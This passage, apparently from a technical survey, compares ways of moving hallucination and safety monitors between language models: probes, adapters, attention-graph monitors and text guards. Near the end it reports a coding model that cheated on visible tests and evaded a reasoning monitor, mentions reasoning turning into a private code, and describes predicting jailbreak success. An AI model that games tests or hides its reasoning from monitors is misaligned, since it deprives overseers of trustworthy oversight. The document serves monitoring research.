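A single adapter for all models would instead have to learn to ignore *D*! possible orders.

The same algebra works for rotations, but it fails after ACT-ViT's shrinking step. Suppose one answer has the activations (1, 0) and (0, −1) at two neighboring layers, and another has (1, −1) at both. Keeping the larger value in each coordinate gives (1, 0) for the first answer and (1, −1) for the second. After a quarter turn of the coordinates, both answers give (1, 1), so no adapter can tell them apart. Averaging the layers would avoid this, because rotating the activations rotates their average in the same way.

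### Results on familiar and new models

Bar-Shalom and colleagues tested the three models on five datasets: trivia, film roles, film reviews, and multi-step questions with and without supporting documents. Each of the 15 model-dataset pairs had 10,000 labeled answers for training, 2,000 of which were for choosing settings.

One ACT-ViT trained on all 15 combinations did better than separate versions in 12 cases, tied in one and did worse in two. The average gain was 1.1 points. Some of that gain may not come from sharing between models, since the joint version was also trained on four more datasets from the same model.

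To test ACT-ViT on a new model, it was trained on two of the models, its backbone was frozen, and only a new adapter was trained on the third. It beat both the best single-position probe and the simple probability scores in 13 of 15 cases, and the average margin over all 15 was 2.1 points. The adapter learned from the new model's labeled answers, so this is not zero-shot transfer.

Reusing the backbone also made little difference to accuracy. The version with the frozen backbone scored higher than an ACT-ViT trained from scratch on the same labeled answers in nine cases and lower in six, and averaged 0.3 points higher. The adapter has so many weights that it may do much of the detecting itself. Freezing a backbone with random weights would test this, but the published experiments don't include that control.

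A pretrained backbone could help more when labels are scarce. On multi-step questions with Mistral, with 1,000 labeled answers, ACT-ViT beat a probe trained on 10,000. But its adapter had already been trained on Mistral's answers from the other four datasets. There is no such result for a new model with few labels, the case that matters most after a model change.

### What internal access adds

LOS-Net, the monitor that reads sorted next-token probabilities, is the baseline for measuring how much a monitor gains from reading activations. The table averages AUROC over the three models.

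| Dataset | LOS-Net | Best single-position probe | ACT-ViT, trained separately | ACT-ViT, trained jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (multi-step questions) | 73.1 | 80.1 | 84.3 | 84.9 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 91.2 | 95.0 | 95.3 | 95.8 |
| Movies (film roles) | 79.2 | 83.9 | 85.5 | 86.5 |

The separately trained ACT-ViT is the fairer comparison with LOS-Net, which was also trained on one combination at a time. It outscored LOS-Net by 7.2 points on average, and a well-placed probe alone outscored LOS-Net by 5.2. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from having access to activations rather than from reading the whole block. In the earlier LOS-Net experiments, probes had a smaller advantage, so the estimate depends on how the probe's position is chosen.

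### ActMap and UniProbe

A detector may need much less input than ACT-ViT uses. *ACTMAP* (Dardini and Calegari, 2026) averages neighboring activation values until 128 remain, averages the layers into 32 rows, and summarizes the values across the answer's tokens with 12 statistics, such as the final value and the slope. The resulting ActMap has 49,152 numbers, compared with 3.3 million in ACT-ViT's grid. Over 12 combinations of model and dataset, the mean AUROC was 82.5% for ActMap and 82.3% for ACT-ViT. ActMap scored higher on seven combinations and ACT-ViT on five.

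An ActMap has the same shape for every model, so a trained detector can run on a new model without an adapter, but it performs barely better than guessing. Detectors trained on two models and tested on a third averaged 51.0%. Moving a detector between the 8-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 gave 52.0% in one direction and 51.7% in the other. This is probably because the same block of neighboring numbers holds different features in each model. Even within one model, shuffling the numbers before averaging lowered AUROC from 88.6% to 71.3%.

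*UniProbe* (Samuel, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to models that answer questions about images. It links image patches, question tokens and answer tokens in a graph, and estimates whether the image supports each answer token. On a test of whether mentioned objects were in the image, its F1 score was 63.1, compared with 41.0 for the best earlier method. The design worked on several vision-language models, but this doesn't show that a detector trained on one would work on another.

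UniProbe offers a way to get labels that takes less effort. The new model captions images whose contents are already known, a program checks which of the mentioned objects are in each image, and the detector trains on the resulting labels. This works only for errors that a program can check.

### Fitting a map without labels

There is some theoretical reason to expect a linear map to be enough. Suppose two models always produce the same logits, with final activations *h* and *h*′ and output matrices *U* and *U*′. Then *h*′*U*′ = *hU*. If *U*′ has full rank, some matrix *U*′⁺ reverses it, and

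*h*′ = *hUU*′⁺

*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) proves that if two models give the same outputs, their last-layer activations differ only by a linear map. It also proves a version for models whose outputs only roughly agree. However, most probes read the middle layers, which the result doesn't cover, and the outputs of two models that a developer wants to swap may differ quite often.

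Alpman and Altun's rotation method is the simplest label-free map. They run 600 ordinary sentences through both models and subtract each model's average. If *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the old and new models' activations for sentence *i*, they find the rotation *R* that minimizes

Σ ‖*b*ᵢ*R* − *a*ᵢ‖²

They can then fold *R* into the probe's weights, so the moved probe costs no more to run than an ordinary one. (When the widths differ, *R* also drops or adds dimensions.)

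More flexible maps fit the sentences better but transfer probes worse, which Alpman and Altun attribute to shrinkage. Ridge regression, for example, fits an unrestricted linear map with a penalty on large weights, so it shrinks directions in which the sentences vary little, whereas a rotation doesn't shrink any direction it covers. With 20,000 sentences, a quarter of the directions held 97.3% of the variation, but the other three quarters held about 40% of the squared weight of a good probe on mathematics problems. Ridge regression shrank the quarter with the least variation about seven times as much as the quarter with the most, which removed much of the probe's signal.

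The choice of probe matters for a similar reason. The probes that transferred best used the difference between the two classes' average activations as their weights. Logistic regression, the usual way to train a linear probe, puts more weight on low-variance directions, which match poorly between models. On a mix of unsafe prompts and harmless prompts that resemble them, the difference-of-means probes reached 97.0% after transfer and the logistic ones 91.1%.

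Using more varied text can help more than adding sentences. Replacing the 600 sentences of plain prose with a mixture of prose, code, dialogue and other languages raised the simple probes' AUROC on an unfamiliar set of prompt injections (instructions hidden in the input) from 78.1% to 88.7%. On four other tasks, increasing the number of plain sentences from 600 to 20,000 raised AUROC only from 88.2% to 89.1%.

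### Moving a detector within a family

Maps between related models can also transfer more than probes. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) fitted linear maps with an added constant between the activations of smaller and larger models of the same family. They trained a map in each direction and penalized the pair if mapping an activation to the other model and back changed it.

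Mapping a larger model's activations into a smaller model's space lets a probe trained on the smaller model be reused on the larger one. Averaged over eight classification tasks, a probe moved from a 70-million-parameter to a 160-million-parameter Pythia model was about as accurate as one trained on the larger model. Sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation into many features, only a few of which are active at a time, were also moved between models. Probes on the moved features usually worked without retraining, though less well than retrained ones.

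Interventions were less reliable. Chen and colleagues took directions that make Gemma-2-2B answer in another language and transferred them to Gemma-2-9B. The transferred directions worked nearly as well as directions found on the larger model for some languages, but hardly at all for others. A monitor only has to rank examples correctly, while an intervention has to change the model's behavior in the right way, so success with one is weak evidence of success with the other.

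### Moving a detector of wrong words

The most encouraging result for detecting hallucinations comes from vision-language models. In *HalluWord*, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on LLaVA-1.5-7B to mark the individual words in an answer that the image contradicts or doesn't support. To use the probe on other models, they ran each new model's answers through LLaVA as well, matched words by their position in the text, and fitted a map by ridge regression. They needed no hallucination labels from the new models, and LLaVA no longer had to run once the map was fitted.

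The table compares the moved probe with one of the same general design that they trained on each model's own labels.

| New model | Wrong words | F1, own probe | F1, moved probe | AUROC, moved probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 10.0% | 55.2 | 53.0 | 90.7 |
| InternVL2-4B | 8.0% | 58.0 | 55.6 | 93.0 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 6.7% | 53.1 | 47.2 | 92.1 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 6.4% | 54.1 | 42.1 | 89.9 |

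The moved probe ranked words well on all four models but lost up to 12 points of F1. Shi and colleagues kept the threshold they had chosen on LLaVA, where 15.6% of the words were wrong. The loss was larger on models that made errors less often, as we would expect if the old threshold flags too many words on those models, but four models are too few to be sure.

This is a better result than LOS-Net's zero-shot transfer on wrong answers, possibly because the label describes how a text relates to an image, which LLaVA can assess even when another model wrote the text. Fitting the map on answers to the same kinds of questions, as Shi and colleagues did, may also have helped more than fitting it on unrelated prose would have. That could explain why ridge regression worked here, although they didn't test a rotation.

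### Adapters compared with anchors

| | Anchored probe | Map from unlabeled text | Adapter trained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data from the new model | Activations for a few hundred anchors | Activations for hundreds or thousands of texts | Up to 10,000 labeled answers in ACT-ViT's tests |
| Old model's activations on the same texts | Needed only to train the probe | Needed for every new map | Not needed |
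| What it can correct | Rotation and uniform scaling | Rotation, or any linear change | Any linear change, and a different link between activations and labels |
| Typical failure | Angles that differ between models | Texts that miss the relevant directions, or shrinkage | Too few labels |

Anchors are the most convenient option if the old model is no longer available. A developer who plans to use a map should save the old model's activations on a set of reference texts before retiring that model.

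Where both methods are possible, maps seem to transfer probes better than anchors do. Across 30 pairs of models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, Alpman and Altun got a typical AUROC of 71.2% with Bakker and Louizos's all-layer anchored probes, and about 11 points more with rotated probes trained the same way. Giving every layer equal weight raised the anchored score only to 73.5%. Alpman and Altun's anchors seem to have been neutral sentences, whereas Bakker and Louizos drew theirs from the monitoring task, so the test may understate how well anchors can work. Anchors also did better in some cases, including a smaller comparison on mathematics problems, where single-layer anchored probes scored 79.9% and rotated logistic probes 74.4%.

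Only an adapter trained with labels can correct for a change in behavior, such as a new model that gives in to users more often. But training with labels also makes a good result harder to interpret, because the adapter could have learned the task from scratch.

A developer without labels would want a warning when a map doesn't cover a problem. Lee and Kondor propose mapping only the directions that a set of existing probes reads, and checking how much of a new probe lies within them. They moved probes from Qwen2.5-7B to Mistral-7B this way, with AUROCs from 66.9% for jailbreaks to 97.2% for sentiment. For privacy violations, which no probe in the set covered, only 1.4% of the new probe lay within those directions, which was a clear warning, and the restricted map scored 67.7%. But a map of the full activations scored 92.9% on the same problem, so a developer who relied on the check would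 have discarded a working monitor.

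## Attention maps and the ordering of heads and layers

A monitor can avoid much of the trouble with activations by reading attention maps instead. An attention map is one head's table of weights, with a row for each token. The weights in a row cover that token and the earlier ones, and they sum to 1.

A text of *N* tokens gives a map with *N* rows and *N* columns, whether the model's activations have 2,560 numbers or 3,840. The coordinate system drops out as well. A head computes its map *A* from queries and keys, two short vectors for each token:

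*A* = softmax(*XW*_Q (*XW*_K)ᵀ / √*d*)

Here *X* has one activation per row, *W*_Q and *W*_K are the head's query and key weights, and *d* is the length of a query. If a rotation *R* turns *X* into *XR*, the matching weights become *R*ᵀ*W*_Q and *R*ᵀ*W*_K, and the rotation cancels. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, describe a similar freedom inside each head. Multiplying *W*_Q by any invertible matrix *M* and *W*_K by the inverse transpose of *M* changes the queries and keys but not their dot products, so the attention map stays the same.

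Attention maps are therefore invariant to the rotations that anchors and adapters have to cancel. But models still differ in how many maps they produce and in what order. Llama-2-13B has 40 layers of 40 heads, or 1,600 maps, while Qwen2.5-3B has 36 layers of 16 heads, or 576. The size of each map also depends on the tokenizer, since splitting "vinegar" into two tokens instead of one adds a row and a column.

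### Swapping two heads

The order of the heads within a layer is arbitrary. Each head collects information from other tokens with its value weights *V*, and its own block *O* of the output projection writes the result back to the residual stream. For two heads, the layer's output is

*A*₁*XV*₁*O*₁ + *A*₂*XV*₂*O*₂

Swapping the heads, including their blocks of the output projection, gives

*A*₂*XV*₂*O*₂ + *A*₁*XV*₁*O*₁

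which is the same sum. Suppose head 1 collects the number 3 and its block multiplies by 2, while head 2 collects 5 and its block multiplies by −1. The output is 6 − 5 = 1 in either order. If the heads trade places but the blocks stay where they were, the output becomes 10 − 3 = 7, so the blocks have to move too.

When heads are reordered, the coordinates of each head also have to stay together. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) considers two heads with four coordinates each. Of the 40,320 ways to rearrange the eight coordinates, only 1,152 keep each head together. In a numerical check, swapping one coordinate between the heads changed the layer's output.

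*Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (Tran, Vo and colleagues, 2024) proves that if two sets of attention weights give the same output for every input, they differ only in the order of the heads and in invertible changes inside each head. The proof assumes that the relevant weight matrices have full rank and that no two heads have the same query-key product. The changes inside a head don't affect its attention map, so changing a layer's weights without changing its output can only reorder the layer's maps.

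The heads in each layer can be reordered independently of those in other layers, so a model with 32 layers of 32 heads has (32!)³² possible orders, a number with 1,134 digits. The layers themselves can't be reordered, because each one works on the output of the one before. The full list of symmetries in *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models* (2026) therefore includes separate head reorderings for every layer but no reordering of layers.

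A feature such as "the weight in layer 12, head 5" therefore has no fixed counterpart in another model.

### Lookback Lens and its head mapping

An early attention monitor got around this by fitting a map between the two models' heads. Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, wanted to detect statements that a supplied document doesn't support. They suspected that a model makes more of these errors when it attends less to the document and more to its own answer so far. For each head, they calculated

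lookback ratio = *C* / (*C* + *G*)

where *C* is the average weight on a token of the context and *G* the average weight on a token the model has already generated. Suppose a head puts 80% of its attention on a 100-token document and 20% on ten generated tokens. Then *C* is 0.008, *G* is 0.02 and the ratio is 0.29. If a different tokenizer produces twice as many tokens everywhere and each pair shares the old weight, both averages halve and the ratio doesn't change.

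The monitor is a logistic regression on the ratios of all heads, averaged over a stretch of the answer, which gives 1,024 inputs for Llama-2-7B. When Chuang and colleagues trained it on question answering and tested it on summaries, it reached an AUROC of 85.3%. In the reverse test, it reached 82.0%. A probe on the activations of layer 28 reached 83.6% and 84.7% in the same two tests.

Moving the monitor to Llama-2-13B involved running the larger model on the smaller one's answers and using linear regression to predict the old model's 1,024 ratios from the new model's 1,600. This took no new labels, but both models had to process the same text, as with the activation maps in the previous section. On question answering, the moved monitor scored 80.6%, compared with 93.3% for one trained on the 13B model. Those tests used stretches of text that an annotator had already marked as correct or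 wrong. On fixed windows of eight tokens, which are closer to what a live monitor would read, the two monitors scored only 62.4% and 63.7%, respectively. Both models belong to the Llama 2 family, so this was a fairly easy transfer.

The signal came from many heads. More attention to the document went with correct statements in some heads and with wrong ones in others. On summaries, the ten most important heads gave 71.2% and the top hundred gave 82.8%, but a hundred heads from the first group alone gave only 75.4%. If a monitor simply averaged the ratio over all heads, the two groups would cancel out.

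### CHARM treats attention as a graph

The lookback ratio reduces each row of a map to one number. *Neural Message-Passing on Attention Graphs for Hallucination Detection* (Frasca, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) describes CHARM, which keeps the individual connections. CHARM builds a graph with a node for each token and links two tokens if at least one head gives the connection a weight above 0.05. On one dataset, this threshold removed 91% of the possible links without lowering accuracy.

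Each link carries a list *e* of the weights from every head in every layer, and each node starts with the weights its token gives to itself. CHARM then updates the nodes by message passing:

new *h*ᵢ = up(*h*ᵢ, Σ msg(*h*ᵢ, *h*ⱼ, *e*ᵢⱼ, *m*ᵢⱼ))

The sum runs over the earlier tokens *j* linked to token *i*, *h* is the list of numbers stored at a node, and *m* marks whether *j* belongs to the prompt or the answer. "Up" and "msg" are small learned networks. A single round can approximate the lookback ratios as closely as desired for texts up to a fixed length. The messages put prompt weights and answer weights in separate slots, the sum adds up each slot, and the update divides to get the ratios.

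On Llama-2-7B, CHARM reached 74.8% on question answering and 75.4% on summaries, compared with 71.9% and 74.4% for a tuned Lookback Lens. Removing the links from CHARM lowered its score on summaries from 75.4% to 70.8%. On three other tasks with Mistral-7B, the better of two CHARM versions beat the best activation probe by 1.2 to 3.3 points.

Frasca and colleagues tested transfer between datasets, with mixed results, but not between models. CHARM isn't built for transfer between models, because the list *e* has a fixed order. In a model with 32 heads per layer, the 357th number is the weight from layer 12, head 5. In another model, the 357th number comes from an unrelated head.

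### How LEMON works

*LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026) builds the symmetry of the heads into a monitor much like CHARM. It first shows how badly the heads of Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B line up, even though both models have 32 layers of 32 heads. Asked to describe a restaurant that closes on Mondays, both wrote that it was open from Monday to Sunday. At the word "Sunday", the lookback ratios of heads in the same position had a correlation of 0.04. Over 104 wrong words that the two models shared, the correlation averaged 0.07 and never exceeded 0.19. Matching heads by position clearly doesn't work here, although this alone doesn't prove that another order would match well.

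LEMON is designed to ignore two kinds of relabeling. The first is a separate reordering of the heads in each layer, which is an exact symmetry. The second is a cyclic shift of the layers, in which every layer moves up by the same number of places and those at the top return to the bottom. No real model has this symmetry. Bar-Shalom and colleagues call it a modeling prior, and it keeps the monitor from relying on absolute layer numbers when models differ in depth.

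To detect hallucinations, LEMON first shrinks the attention graph. It drops the attention between prompt tokens, discards weights below 0.1, and merges the prompt into one node. It then groups the answer's tokens into windows of eight and averages their weights. This makes maps of different sizes manageable, but the result still depends on the tokenizer. If one tokenizer splits a word in two, a weight of 0.12 might become 0.07 and 0.05, and LEMON would discard both.

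Each node and each link keeps its weights in a grid with a row for every layer and a column for every head. LEMON converts each weight into 16 numbers, using the same conversion in every cell of the grid. For nodes, the conversion also takes in the probability that the language model gave to the token. One or two rounds of message passing follow:

new *h*ᵢ = up((1 + ε)*h*ᵢ + Σ (*h*ⱼ + *e*ⱼᵢ))

where ε is a learned number. The update "up" has to be equivariant to reorderings of the heads. The simpler version, LEMON per-cell, applies one small network to every cell separately. The other, LEMON-W, adds two parts. The first lets the heads within a layer exchange information, using the same network for every layer. The second adds up the heads in each layer, lets these totals exchange information, and copies the results back to all the heads.

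Next, a small transformer processes each head's sequence of windows separately, and its output for a window doesn't depend on later windows. LEMON then averages over all heads and layers, and another small network turns the 16 averages into a score for each window. Because no step uses later text, LEMON can score an answer while the model is still generating it.

### What LEMON can and can't represent

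The per-cell version has the *Deep Sets* form, with heads as the elements:

score = ρ(average of φ(head))

Here φ stands for all the processing LEMON applies to one head's map and the token probabilities. LEMON keeps each head's weights together across the whole text, so it can follow one head from window to window, whereas LOS-Net sorts every position separately. LEMON can also apply different treatment to the two groups of heads that Chuang and colleagues found, provided that φ can distinguish the groups by their maps.

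However, the per-cell version ignores far more than the exact symmetry requires. Moving a head from layer 2 to layer 30 doesn't change the score. LEMON-W takes into account which heads share a layer, but the transformer that compares layers has no position markers, so it treats the layers as an unordered set. If a pattern signals an error in late layers but is normal in early ones, neither version can use that difference unless the maps also differ in some other way.

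Averaging creates another weakness. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* points out that one head can be split into two heads with the same map, whose outputs add up to the original's. The split doesn't change the model's behavior, but LEMON counts that map twice in its average. (Tran and colleagues' result excludes this case by requiring distinct heads.) Two models that do the same job with different numbers of similar heads could therefore get different scores.

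### Detecting hallucinations in new models

Bar-Shalom and colleagues held out each of six models in turn, trained LEMON on the other five, and applied it to the held-out model with no labels or retraining. The task was to find unsupported statements in answers to questions, news summaries, and descriptions of businesses. The table shows AUROC averaged over these three types of text. The aligned version of Lookback Lens looks at layers of similar relative depth and pairs the heads with the closest average lookback ratios.

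| New model | Token probability | Lookback Lens, aligned | CHARM | LEMON-W | LEMON per-cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 57.8 | 61.3 | 45.5 | 71.4 | 74.9 |
| Llama-2-13B | 52.3 | 54.2 | 57.3 | 73.8 | 75.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 67.6 | 57.5 | 42.2 | 68.2 | 68.5 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 58.3 | 60.6 | 44.2 | 63.9 | 64.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 61.6 | 50.1 | 41.9 | 66.0 | 66.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 61.1 | 58.7 | 57.8 | 63.6 | 66.3 |
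| Average | 59.8 | 57.1 | 48.1 | 67.8 | 69.4 |

Lookback Lens without alignment averaged 51.5%, and a probe on activations padded to equal length averaged 51.4%. Both are close to guessing.

LEMON's advantage over token probability is largest on question answering, where its per-cell version averaged 76%, an 18-point lead. On summaries and business descriptions it averaged 66%, a lead of only five or six points, and on Mistral-7B plain token probability beat it on both tasks.

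Every new model in this test also had a relative in the training set. For example, when Llama-2-7B was the target, Llama-2-13B was one of the sources. A second test gives stronger evidence about unrelated models. Bar-Shalom and colleagues applied the trained monitors to ten more models, which answered general-knowledge questions from memory. LEMON per-cell averaged 67.7% and token probability 53.8%. On the six models with no relative in the training set (two versions of Pythia, three sizes of SmolLM2, and Phi-4-mini), LEMON averaged about 68%. It did worse than token probability only on Phi-4-mini, at 55.1% against 59.7%. Each model contributed at most 100 answers, so the individual scores are rough. The questions came with no source document, so LEMON must be detecting something other than neglect of a source.

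Label quality may explain some of the differences between models. LEMON per-cell averaged 73% on the three of the original six models that had published annotations, and 66% on the other three, for which a larger Qwen model marked the errors. In a check of 90 answers labeled by the Qwen model, most of the labeling mistakes were supported statements marked as errors.

An AUROC below 70% is modest for a deployed monitor, and the published results don't include the share of errors caught at a fixed false-positive rate. In one published test, LEMON cut an answer off when an error seemed likely. On question answering with Llama-2-13B, users would have received 90% of the text, with a hallucination rate more than 43% lower. LEMON per-cell also had its highest AUROC, 85.1%, on this model and task, so other models would probably benefit less.

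A developer who has labels from the new model needs LEMON less. Bar-Shalom and colleagues added a second output to LEMON that developers can refit to a new model. The refitted per-cell version beat a Lookback Lens trained on the same ten labeled examples by 2.2 points, but the two were about equal with more examples.

### Symmetry or more training models?

The gain could come from the symmetry or from training on several models. The experiments allow a rough separation, using the same hallucination tasks.

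| Monitor | Source models | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability, no training | 0 | 59.8 |
| CHARM | 1 | 50.4 |
| CHARM | 5 | 48.1 |
| LEMON without the equivariant update | 5 | 58.7 |
| Learned monitor of token probabilities only | 5 | 64.5 |
| LEMON per-cell without token probabilities | 5 | 65.6 |
| LEMON per-cell | 1 | 66.9 |
| LEMON per-cell | 5 | 69.4 |

Most of the gain on new models seems to come from the symmetry. Replacing the equivariant update with ordinary layers that mix heads in a fixed order lowered the score by 10.7 points, even with five source models. Using one source model instead of five lowered LEMON per-cell's score by only 2.5 points. The five models also supplied more training examples, so that small difference may not be due to the variety of models. CHARM did not improve with the extra models.

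The choice of source model matters, though. LEMON-W trained only on Llama-2-7B averaged 57.6% on the other five models, below token probability at 60.2%. LEMON per-cell trained only on Qwen2.5-3B averaged 69.0% on the other five, close to the 70.0% it reached on the same targets when trained on five source models for each.

The table also shows that attention maps seem to account for only part of the ten-point lead over token probability. A small transformer trained on token probabilities, without attention maps, reached 64.5%, and adding the maps raised that by about five points. Mixing the maps in a fixed order was worse than leaving them out.

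The ablations don't test whether randomly shuffling the heads during training would teach an ordinary network the same symmetry. They also don't separate the reordering of heads, which is exact, from the treatment of layers, which isn't. The comparison with aligned heads is weak because the alignment matched only averages and used one answer from the new model at a time. The regression by Chuang and colleagues uses far more information, but nobody has compared it with LEMON on the same task.

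### Predicting whether a jailbreak will succeed

Bar-Shalom and colleagues also used LEMON to predict, from the prompt alone, whether an attack would succeed. They added the same adversarial suffix, a string of apparent gibberish, to 3,000 harmful requests. The share that got a harmful answer ranged from 7.8% on Llama-2-13B to 51.6% on Mistral-Nemo, so whether a prompt is labeled a successful attack depends heavily on the model.

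Over the six held-out models, LEMON-W averaged 65.0% and the per-cell version 63.3%. A simple score of how much the last token attends to the system instructions averaged 58.5%, CHARM 50.1%, and the activation probe 47.2%. One of the two LEMON versions came first on three models. On Llama-2-13B, CHARM did better, with 73.7% against 69.5%, and on Qwen2.5-3B the simple attention score was highest.

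Every prompt was harmful and had the same suffix, so this test does not measure how well LEMON tells attacks from ordinary requests. The comparison also lacks a classifier that reads only the words of the request. Some requests may be easier to get past any model, and such a classifier would help determine how much of LEMON's score comes from that difference between requests.

### Models with altered or missing maps

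All of these monitors assume that each head produces an ordinary map, but many newer models depart from this. Grouped-query attention is the mildest change. Several heads share keys and values but have separate queries, so each still has its own map. Heads can trade places only within their group, and whole groups can trade places with each other, so the exact symmetry is smaller. With 32 heads in eight groups of four, there are about 4 × 10¹⁵ possible orders per layer instead of 3 × 10³⁵. LEMON ignores head order entirely, so it still runs, but it can't use the information about which heads share keys. The Mistral and Qwen models in its tests already have this design.

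Sliding-window attention lets each token attend only to the most recent part of the text. With a 1,000-token window, once an answer is longer than 1,000 tokens, heads with this limit can't attend to the document directly, and their lookback ratios are zero whether the answer is right or wrong. Information from the document can still reach the answer through other layers, so a monitor trained on full attention could wrongly treat these zeros as evidence that the answer doesn't draw on the document.

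Linear attention and state-space layers don't compute a map at all. They keep a running summary of the text, which takes less memory. In a simple state-space layer, the summary *s* and output *y* at token *i* are

*s*ᵢ = *a*ᵢ*s*ᵢ₋₁ + *b*ᵢ*x*ᵢ and *y*ᵢ = *c*ᵢ*s*ᵢ

where *x* is the input and *a*, *b* and *c* are numbers the layer computes. Expanding the first equation gives the weight of an earlier token *j* in output *i*:

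*c*ᵢ *a*ᵢ *a*ᵢ₋₁ … *a*ⱼ₊₁ *b*ⱼ

So one can reconstruct a table that resembles an attention map. If every *a* is 0.5 and every *b* and *c* is 1, the current token has weight 1, the one before it 0.5 and the one before that 0.25. But these weights can be negative and don't have to add up to 1, so a threshold such as 0.1 doesn't mean the same thing as it does in an attention map. Building the table also takes the computation that the layer was designed to avoid.

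Some models, such as Qwen3.5-9B, mix such layers with ordinary attention. LEMON could run on the remaining maps, because it averages over however many heads there are. A model with attention in eight of its 32 layers and 32 heads in each would supply 256 maps, compared with 1,024 if every layer used attention. The experiments with Lookback Lens, CHARM and LEMON include no model of this kind, so it isn't known how far accuracy would fall.

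Even when a model uses ordinary attention, the software may never store the maps, because fast attention routines process the text in blocks and keep only the final output. For a text of 4,000 tokens, 1,024 full maps at two bytes per weight would take up about 33 gigabytes. While the model is writing, each new token adds only one row per map, or about 8 megabytes across all the maps. LEMON's hallucination monitor needs only the rows for the answer, but its jailbreak monitor reads attention within the prompt and so needs the full maps for the prompt.

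Bar-Shalom and colleagues had to replace the fast routine with a slower one to get the attention weights. On Llama-2-13B, monitoring added 6% to the time per token for LEMON per-cell and 8% for LEMON-W. The per-cell network took 0.3 of the 2.6 extra milliseconds, and the rest went to extracting the maps and updating the graph. These timings come from a single example, and the slowdown could be greater for long documents or on servers that rely more heavily on fast routines.

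## Monitors that read only the text

A monitor that reads only text needs no attention maps, activations or probabilities, so it still works when the watched model's vocabulary, width or layers change. If *T* is the text of a conversation, the monitor's score is *f*(*T*), and any two models that produce the same conversation get the same score. The monitors in earlier sections don't depend on the numbering of tokens or the order of heads, and this one depends on nothing about a model except what it writes. Zero-shot transfer to a new model therefore takes no work, although the new model writes different text.

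### What a new model still changes

A model change barely affects a monitor that reads only the user's prompts, because the new model doesn't write them. A monitor that also reads answers depends on which model wrote them. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) gives statistical guarantees for language models that label text as safe or unsafe. Each guarantee holds for one combination of prompts and the model that answers them, so a new model requires newly labeled samples of its answers.

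The style of the training answers can affect a guard model's performance even when the labels are equally good. *ExpGuard* (2026), which presents a guard model for finance, medicine and law, replaced the 7-billion-parameter model that wrote its training answers with a stronger 24-billion-parameter one. The guard then did better on the paper's own test set but worse on older public benchmarks, probably because smaller or older models had written many of the answers in those benchmarks.

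No model seems to write answers that are easy for every guard to judge consistently. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) collected eight models' answers to 6,795 harmful queries and counted how often a guard changed its verdict on an answer when retrieved documents were added to its input. Answers from Gemma-7B produced the fewest changes for Llama Guard 2 and 4 but the most for GPT-OSS-20B.

Some tests use answers from models newer than the guard. *ReasoningShield* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested existing guards on answers and written reasoning from models released in 2025. WildGuard dates from 2024, so it can't have been trained on these models' output. The table gives F1 scores in percent, first for answers and then for reasoning.

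| Guard | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Grok-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 53.9 / 21.4 | 65.3 / 52.7 | 67.3 / 53.4 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 45.3 / 23.0 | 34.9 / 18.9 | 44.7 / 29.3 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 21.3 / 3.5 | 43.6 / 37.1 | 57.9 / 52.3 |

These scores are poor, since about half the texts were unsafe and a guard that flagged everything would get an F1 of about 67. The test included no older models for comparison, so we can't tell how much of the problem comes from the models being new and how much from the choice of questions or a different definition of harm. The drop from answers to reasoning is easier to interpret, since the same models wrote both. Reasoning is longer, and a harmful step can appear in the middle of a text that ends with a safe conclusion.

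Much of that drop seems fixable. Li and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter guard on 7,000 examples of reasoning from four open models. It reached an F1 of 91.8% on a test set that also included reasoning from four commercial models absent from its training data. A text monitor may therefore need retraining when the kind of text changes, but not for every new model. A switch to records of agents using tools is another such change. *AgentDoG* (2026) found that general-purpose models judged these records better than existing guards did, perhaps because most guards had been trained on short chats.

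Language is a further risk, and one that many tests miss. The main evaluation in *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), for example, covers only English.

### Training changes how readable the reasoning is

A model's written reasoning can be the most useful text for a monitor, but some providers hide it, and training can change what it reveals. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-120B to reason more briefly and had another model rate, from 0 to 4, how complete and understandable its reasoning was. On difficult science questions, the average rating fell from 3.79 to 3.48. Monitorability fell much more when they trained a small coding model against a monitor of its reasoning. That monitor then caught only 1.4% of the programs that passed the visible tests by cheating.

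Their remedy rewards reasoning that is informative about the answer. For a prompt *x*, the model produces *n* pairs of reasoning *z* and answer *o*, and each pair earns

*r*ᵢ = (1/|*o*ᵢ|) × [log *P*(*o*ᵢ | *x*, *z*ᵢ) − log( (1/*n*) Σ *P*(*o*ᵢ | *x*, *z*ₖ) )]

where |*o*ᵢ| is the answer's length in tokens. Suppose a one-token answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 after three other samples. The average is 0.3, and the reward is log(0.8/0.3), or about 0.98. If the answer were equally likely after all four, the reward would be zero. The training concentrates on the least informative reasoning, and a penalty discourages the model from changing which answers follow from a given piece of reasoning. Without the penalty, the model could turn its reasoning into a private code.

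This recovered 56% of the loss from brief reasoning while keeping 80% of the savings in length. In the coding model, the monitor's catch rate rose to 37%, and its false alarm rate was 3.9% instead of 2.9%. The model also cheated much less often.

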